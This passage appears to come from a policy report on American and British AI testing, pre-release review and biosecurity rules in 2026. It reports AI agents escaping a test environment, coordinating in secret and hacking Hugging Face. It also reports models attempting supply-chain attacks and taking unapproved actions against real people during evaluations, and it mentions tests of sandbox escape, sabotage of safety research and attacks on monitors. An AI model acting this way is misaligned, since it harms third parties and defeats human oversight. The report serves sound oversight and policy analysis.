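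The center has continued this part of the mission under its third name. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that access to a model gives a person attempting a harmful task. The subject is familiar from the old institute's work, but the "SI" in the title is new. Comments on the draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), are open until February 22, 2027.

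### Loss of control

Loss of control was covered less consistently. Biden's order named models that evade human control as one of three main dangers, but the 2025 mission does not mention them. The word "demonstrable" probably made the omission easier to defend, since in mid-2025 officials could point to real cyberattacks but not to a serious loss of control. The mission does mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. Read literally, it requires the center to look for hidden behavior in a Chinese model but not in an American one.

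The subject returned as a security issue in October 2026, when the center joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents (AI systems that act on their own toward a given goal). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise controls the operator set up to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

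The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent. That leaves the agent's own conduct, which is very close to the third danger in Biden's order. The trade press described this conduct more bluntly, as in Townsend's (2026) headline, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. The federal government now recommends part of SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed, which would have made the ability to shut down a model compulsory.

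A second document from the same season, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers a still wider range of risks. It summarizes a report on a meeting of more than 400 people that May. The report counts as incidents both attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". This is close to the usual definition of AI safety, although the word "safety" is missing. NIST traces the report to the AI Action Plan, so the plan led to some work on accidents as well as attacks.

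I would therefore be wrong to call loss of control a dropped subject.

### Bias, misinformation and other harms to society

Officials in both countries openly dropped bias. The Action Plan told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its risk guidance, and Britain excluded bias in its announcement. According to Nextgov/FCW, Kelly said in March 2024 that the US institute was focusing on watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real, but the current mission does not include watermarks.

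Some social harms are still covered where officials can describe them as crime or foreign interference. Britain's institute works on fraud and child sexual abuse. The American center examines "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' models, which includes some misinformation, but not what domestic models or politicians might spread. NIST's research agreements also dropped "AI fairness" and made "ideological bias" a priority instead.

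These cuts barely weaken defenses against weapons or AI systems that escape human control, but they removed the part of the program most likely to help people denied a job or a loan because of a faulty model.

### The dispute over the word "security"

The day after Lutnick's announcement, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote that the American emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation" (Carvao, 2025). He found the secretary's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick had promised both that standards imposed "under the guise of national security" would no longer limit innovators and that their systems would remain secure by national security standards.

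In July 2025 Carvao went further, arguing that "language is never neutral" because the way officials describe an institution reflects what they think it is for. He thought the old name stood for long-term risk reduction and public accountability, and the new one for putting innovation, speed and competitiveness first. The mission text supports his point about competitiveness, which now has its own line. His point about accountability is harder to judge from the names, since the old institute's agreements didn't entitle the public to see its tests either.

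Treating AI risks as a security matter can also distort which risks officials cover, because it encourages them to start by looking for an enemy. The 2025 mission fits this concern, since it looks for hidden behavior only in foreign models. But two security agencies helped write the October guidance, which advises on incidents in which, by definition, no enemy gave the agent its instructions.

Defenders of the new language reply that it allowed the work to continue. Axios reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group, and that both parties had considered the institute important. In 2025 Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the administration for understanding that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". The NSA's participation is better evidence for the defenders' claim than that early praise. Its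 unit, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026), signed guidance on human oversight of AI agents, and the agency seems unlikely to have signed a paper on "AI safety" under this president.

Still, the new names may have influenced the choice of risks less than changes in the AI systems did. The October guidance attributes the new problems mainly to the independence and advanced cyber abilities of the latest systems, which would have worried the NSA whatever NIST called its center. Bipartisan support for the old institute also suggests that the word "safety" was easier to sell than defenders of the change assume.

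## Government testing of frontier models

The testing program survived the change of government. By May 2026 the US center had agreements with five developers, up from two in 2024. It has had little money and several directors in that time. Nearly everything it now publishes about particular models is about Chinese ones.

### How an evaluation works

No federal law requires developers to show unreleased models to the government, so an evaluation begins with an agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently give testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A public chatbot will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers would learn little from it about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

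Some tests are questions with known answers. In others, testers give the model a computer and tools and leave it to work on a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The findings inform the government and help the developer improve its product. The center may publish a report, but often does not.

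Scores depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Britain's AISI found in 2026 that giving an AI agent more computing power changed its measured ability and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's working to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because a better setup might have raised it.

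### From two agreements to five

The US institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That April, it had agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly. The two institutes published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

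Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. Axios reported significant changes at the institute early in Trump's term and said it was expected to shift from safety to acceleration. Testing still continued, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept participating under the renegotiated terms.

On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed. Every major American frontier developer was then included, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This largely answered the complaint that the 2024 agreements had left most of them out. The center's count of more than 40 evaluations dates from the same day. It includes tests done before and after release, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, so it does not mean that the center examined 40 models before release.

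Its leadership was much less stable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to become director in spring 2026. Officials pushed him out after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, Rozen reported for Reuters. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily.

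### Money and staff

The center received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Another $10 million, a loan from a federal technology fund spread over 2025 and 2026, brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Most of the increase would fund rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The White House drew up the request before Anthropic released Mythos.

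The center counts seventeen tasks that the Action Plan assigned to it, but its regular appropriation did not grow to match. IFP estimates that a center able to do all of them would cost $84 million a year, and a minimal version $26 million. IFP wants a larger center, so its estimate may be too high, but Michael Kratsios, the administration's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources." Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

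Public information about staff is less complete. The careers page of CAISSI, as the center is now called, describes six small teams, which work on agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. At the end of September 2026, none was hiring. In an earlier job notice, CAISI used a fast-track hiring power on the grounds that NIST had a "severe shortage of candidates". Kratsios said that the experts the government needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Higher private-sector pay explains why vacancies are hard to fill, but not why the center had none open a few months after Mythos.

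### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model the center had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier.

The testers used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They combined the results with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is

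p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The testers fitted these values to the observed results, gave the five fields equal weight, and put abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

The table gives a selection of the scores that CAISI published.

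| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
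| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. However, the three models scored similarly on the well-known science and mathematics tests. In DeepSeek's own report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The larger gap appeared on tests DeepSeek had not reported, including two that are not public.

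The center's testing was careful. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. The hacking score is a weak point because the testers estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

The evaluation provides little evidence about danger because only the hacking challenges directly measure an ability that could do severe harm. The other tests mostly show which models are ahead. The center also compared prices, which matter to companies competing for customers but have little to do with safety. It found DeepSeek's model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. When the British institute looked at hacking alone, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the closed frontier models, compared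 with the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

### Kimi K3, tested with Britain

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI looked more directly at danger by jointly assessing the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The institutes published their findings on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

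The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

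The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished it in six and seven of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

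The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its lower scores are only partly reassuring, because a weaker model that cooperates could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

### The tilt toward foreign models

In 2024 the American institute published evaluations of American models. Since it was renamed, all the named models in the evaluations NIST lists have been Chinese: DeepSeek's systems, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The first of these evaluations, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

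The center's published work clearly leans toward foreign models, but its testing may not, since it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and published only a few. The center can test a downloadable Chinese model without an agreement with its developer, whereas an American company that shares an unreleased model has commercial reasons to want discretion. The emphasis on competitiveness could also explain the pattern, because officials in Washington welcome reports that a Chinese model lags, while finding an American model dangerous is awkward for everyone involved.

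In June 2026 officials restricted publication further, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They reportedly told the center to pause public reports on its reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing as far as possible. In his letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and praised the center for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The center published its Kimi K3 assessment about six weeks after the reported order, so any pause in its reports on Chinese models was short.

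### Guidance on uplift and incidents

The center also writes methods for others to use, such as NIST's November draft on measuring uplift. Because uplift depends on the person using the model and a benchmark tests only the model, the natural way to measure uplift is to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. A model might answer difficult biology questions and still add little to what a novice could find online. Shared methods would make developers' results easier to compare. They could also serve commercial purposes, since the center's applied systems team uses uplift studies to measure how much AI raises productivity.

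The October guidance on incidents would apply to testers as well as developers. NIST, NSA and CISA advise both to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws. They recommend giving each agent only the access it needs, using disposable computing infrastructure where possible, restricting communication between agents and watching for ways to copy a model's weights. They also advise organizations to rehearse their incident response and track near-misses, meaning events that could easily have become control incidents.

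### The British institute

Two months before that guidance appeared, Britain's institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organizations during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute changed its testing protocols and described its new security measures on October 1. Later that month, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software or services that victims rely on. The episode shows that testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, and that the institute was willing to publish an embarrassing failure.

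AISI has considerably more funding than the American center. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the national budget that Britain spends on AISI. That is more than fifty times what the American center had in 2026. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

AISI's access has widened over the same period. By the end of 2025, it had a research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the agreements the company signed with the British and American bodies in May 2026. AISI tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for signs that it might act against its developers' intentions. It has also attacked the internal monitoring systems that AI companies use to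 catch misbehaving agents, looking for weaknesses.

The two bodies differ most clearly in what they publish. Detailed public assessments of new American models usually come from AISI rather than its American counterpart. AISI released evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the Mythos evaluation had made many other countries keen to work with the institute.

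The British program also covers loss of control more fully than the American teams do. It has tested whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they can escape the closed environments that testers run them in. The closest activity the American teams list concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

### Whether voluntary testing changes anything

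Neither institute can block a release under its agreements. A developer can launch a model despite an alarming test result, so critics reasonably ask what the testing achieves.

Government testing has led to some security fixes. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said that its work with NIST uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it then fixed, and the company extended the collaboration to testing its AI agents. The British institute has described similar voluntary work on model security with OpenAI and Anthropic. These benefits are real, but the evidence for them comes from the participants, who have an incentive to publicize their successes.

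Such repairs also suit the developer, because a security hole in its product threatens its own customers. A developer has a harder time acting on a finding that its model is too good at hacking. No patch removes that ability without making the model worse at legitimate security work, so the developer may have to delay the release or limit access, and both cost money. The published repairs are little help in judging whether a company would do either because of a tester's finding. OpenAI did limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but only after the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, so the threat of similar action may have mattered more than any test.

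Testing can also warn the government, but its record there is disappointing. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force after Mythos appeared, and weeks later the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. The testing program was well over a year old by then, so either its warnings did not reach the right people or nobody acted on them in time.

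Government purchasing might give the tests more force. The center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the new testing agreements were a form of "political insurance" for corporate technology buyers. But they are not very dependable protection, since the Pentagon designated Anthropic, one of the center's two original partners, a security risk in March 2026.

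According to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte said the attack showed the urgency of the center's mission. But OpenAI had already been sharing its models with government testers for nearly two years, so a larger budget alone may not prevent another attack.

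## Federal review of models before release in 2026

When Anthropic finished Mythos in April 2026, the company alone decided who could use it, and it chose a limited set of vetted organizations. On May 13, lawmakers wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about the large number of software flaws that such models would uncover. They asked for "trusted defenders" to have more access to these tools, subject to controls (Rep. Latta's office, 2026).

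Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on May 21 but called off the ceremony. He worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order*. On June 2, he signed the version with the shorter review period. A LessWrong commentary, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, defends the cut, arguing that the original 90 days was longer than an entire product cycle.

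### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to complete two tasks.

They first had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, whose center already had testing agreements with five developers, received only a consulting role.

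The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Those 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the general public may wait longer than a month.

Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite this section as authority for a license, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them, which a later clause expressly preserves. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on the disclaimer to sue over a blocked release.

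Much of the rest of the order concerns ordinary cyber defense, including a clearinghouse for software flaws, stricter enforcement of hacking laws and better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

### How one model would go through review

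Suppose a company is finishing a model called Heron. It plans to keep the model's weights private, and its own tests show that Heron can break into corporate networks. The order and press reports about the later framework suggest roughly this path:

1. The company asks the government whether Heron is covered. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the industry briefing told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that officials had clearly defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
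2. Officials run the classified cyber tests, and the NSA director decides whether Heron passes the threshold. They share the assessment with the company only "as appropriate".
3. The company hands over a nearly launch-ready version for up to 30 days. Officials reportedly keep it in a high-security environment, log every access and limit use by the company's own employees.
4. The company and the government agree on trusted partners. A maker of hospital software, for example, might use Heron to find and repair flaws in its own products.
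5. The company releases Heron to everyone else.

The order does not set a passing grade for the third step, and the company can decline to take part. The framework would not currently apply if the company published Heron's weights. Officials told industry executives in August that they might add open-weight models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

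### The directive against Anthropic

Ten days after the signing, Anthropic found that cooperating with the government did not guarantee a release. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company had launched Fable 5 that week for all users and the closely related Mythos 5 for a restricted group called the Glasswing partners. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview of its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

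The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, could access either model. Officials gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) in its later suit over the framework. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

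The department did not publicly explain its decision. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that trace the decision to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read one codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had found only minor, known vulnerabilities that way, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

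Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot examine the government's evidence. But Anthropic's warning about the standard is persuasive regardless of who was right about the facts, because developers do not know how to make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. If one narrow bypass justified a recall, hardly any frontier model could stay on the market.

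The department removed the controls in two steps. In a letter on June 26, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, 18 days after its first letter, the department lifted all the controls on both models. It had not disclosed who the trusted partners were or how it had chosen them.

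### The legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says his department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

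Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

There are reasons to doubt that these powers applied to Anthropic's models. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter identified no such item. The department had also never treated a model itself as controlled technology, although a 2025 rule that the administration declined to enforce had covered model weights.

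Export controls are harder to apply to remote access, because a customer who queries Fable receives an answer but never holds a copy of the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power to do so.

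The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, whereas the letter applied to every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The Cato Institute quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who wrote that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", a description that fits chatbots poorly.

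The government might still win in court. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that judges give it considerable leeway on national security. In March, commentators predicted that courts would quickly strike down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but it was still in force in June. Mayer Brown also accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. The objection about remote access still seems the strongest, because it rests on the department's own advice. Judges may never rule on it, because lifting the controls left little to decide in the customer's lawsuit.

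### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman introduced the change with the words "Bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

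On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. No published law or rule required OpenAI to wait those twelve days, and it did not have to sign anything resembling a license. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening because of actions by the same government that was asking it to wait.

### The unpublished framework

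The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to the public just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials briefed a wider group of companies the next day.

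Advocates of both lighter and stricter AI regulation objected to keeping the framework secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and said it could not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

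Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had produced 132 pages, but he described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On October 30, the national cyber director's office withheld everything else it had found. The Information made the refusal public in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which notes that the two sides had reached an agreement over the records in September.

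According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index of withheld documents lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. The framework, dated July 31, takes up seven pages. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying partners who could use a covered model before its release. Officials drew those names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

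The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials began clearing partners more than a month before the framework existed and continued after it was finished. The messages are good evidence that the program operates, but they do not show how carefully anyone tested the models.

The government's reasons for secrecy are hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The first exemption it cited for withholding the framework covers information classified for national security. The government pointed only to a May 24 draft of the executive order for the program's legal authority, and it withheld that draft too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims, and nothing public since early November suggests that the White House has changed its position.

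### Comparison with the 2023 reporting duty

The new powers are stronger than Biden's at the moment of release and weaker before it.

| | Reporting duty under the 2023 order | Voluntary framework of 2026 | Directive of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing | Defense Production Act | No statute named publicly | Export control law |
| Trigger | Published computation thresholds | Classified cyber threshold | A letter to one company |
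| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Days after launch |
| Developer's obligation | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None on paper | Obtain a license before any foreign national could use the models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on paper | Yes, in effect |
| Dangers named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control | Cyberattacks | None publicly; reportedly cyberattacks |

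The Biden administration learned about large models before they were trained but could not block their release. Under Trump, companies have no legal duty to tell the government about a model before launch day, but they can be forced to withdraw it within hours of launch.

The 2026 framework could still give officials better information about cyber risks than the reporting duty, because it lets them examine the model instead of reading the developer's account of its own tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that reviewers could miss risks if important developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

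### Licensing or voluntary cyber defense

Critics began calling the new system licensing almost at once. The free-market R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that the directive was the same preclearance the order disclaimed, "applied with even less process". The Center for American Progress, on the left, accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did.

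A company that needs a license has to get permission before it sells, and the authorities can punish it for selling without one. Lutnick's directive did impose a license requirement, but only on one company and only after launch. OpenAI's experience is closer to ordinary licensing, since the company delayed a product and launched it widely once officials agreed. If another leading developer released a covered model without review and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the system is voluntary.

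The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because AI developers in June lacked two protections that drug companies have. A drug company that applies for approval knows what evidence it needs, and it can challenge a refusal. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that makes a similar point. He argues that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

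That lack of rules also makes favoritism hard to rule out. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence proves that this dispute led to the June directive. But with no published standard, the government cannot easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

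The voluntary reading explains the order's design better. On this reading, the order's purpose would be to give defenders, such as power companies and software makers, time to repair their systems before criminals get an equally capable tool. This would also explain the trusted partners and the clearinghouse, which the White House launched on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. According to the White House press release, the program had already begun to collect and rank software flaws. It depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. A senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if that law were not extended.

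The exemption for open-weight models weakens this account. An attacker can download such a model, and nobody can recall it. A voluntary American framework could not have bound Chinese developers, but it could have invited American developers to submit their open models.

Most plausibly, the order set up a cyber defense program and the directive made it risky for companies to stay out. This also explains why some critics found the policy too strong and others too weak. When Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. Ten days later the Commerce Department acted far more forcefully than the order provides for, but no rule requires it to do so again when a model is dangerous.

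### Whether this is safety policy

Delaying the release of a powerful hacking tool until defenders have repaired their systems prevents serious harm from misuse, so it counts as safety policy even if officials prefer to call it security. However, under the order's text, a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify for review even if it could help someone make a pathogen. The framework's reported wording, "national security risks", could be broad enough to include such a model, but outsiders can't tell.

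The design is even less suited to loss of control. The July attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents that escaped their test environment while OpenAI was testing them internally. According to Protect Democracy, independent evaluators found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the behavior to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another.

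Officials reportedly ask companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A review at that stage would have come too late to prevent this attack, which began while the company was still testing. The reported limits on employees' access might reduce such risks during the 30 days, but not in the preceding months. Biden's reporting duty applied earlier, but officials would have learned only what the company had already noticed.

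OpenAI and the independent evaluators published detailed accounts of the incident within about six weeks. The government has not said whether it would look for the same behavior in its own review.

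## Biosecurity rules against AI-assisted biological threats

The government relies heavily on the screening of synthetic DNA orders, a check outside the AI industry, to guard against biological threats. The June 2026 order does not name these threats.

Both parties wanted the measure, and President Trump ordered a stricter version less than four months after taking office. But federally funded laboratories then went eighteen months without a settled rule.

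### Why DNA orders are a point of control

A chatbot can supply a design or instructions, but building a virus from them also requires physical genetic material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis, the step that turns a digital sequence into real DNA or RNA, as the key place to intercept misuse. A check at that step works the same way whichever model the buyer used, including open-weight models.

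Officials worried about synthetic DNA long before chatbots. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists in New York State reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic material using a published sequence. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a small piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. The reporter had taken scientific advice to keep the fragment as harmless as possible, but the story showed that many suppliers did not check their orders.

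Suppliers screen both the ordered sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any close match. The supplier confirms every buyer's identity and, for a sequence of concern, asks whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it. Warning signs include a stated purpose that doesn't fit the buyer's job and unusual payment or shipping arrangements. Federal guidance specifies when suppliers should contact the FBI.

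The hardest technical choice is the minimum length of sequence to check. Checking shorter sequences produces more false alarms, and each one takes up an expert's time, which matters more as DNA gets cheaper. But a high minimum leaves shorter pieces unchecked. Federal guidance set the minimum at 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) in 2010 and lowered it to 50 in 2023.

### The 2024 framework

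On April 29, 2024, Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which it presented as a way to manage AI's risks while keeping its benefits for biology.

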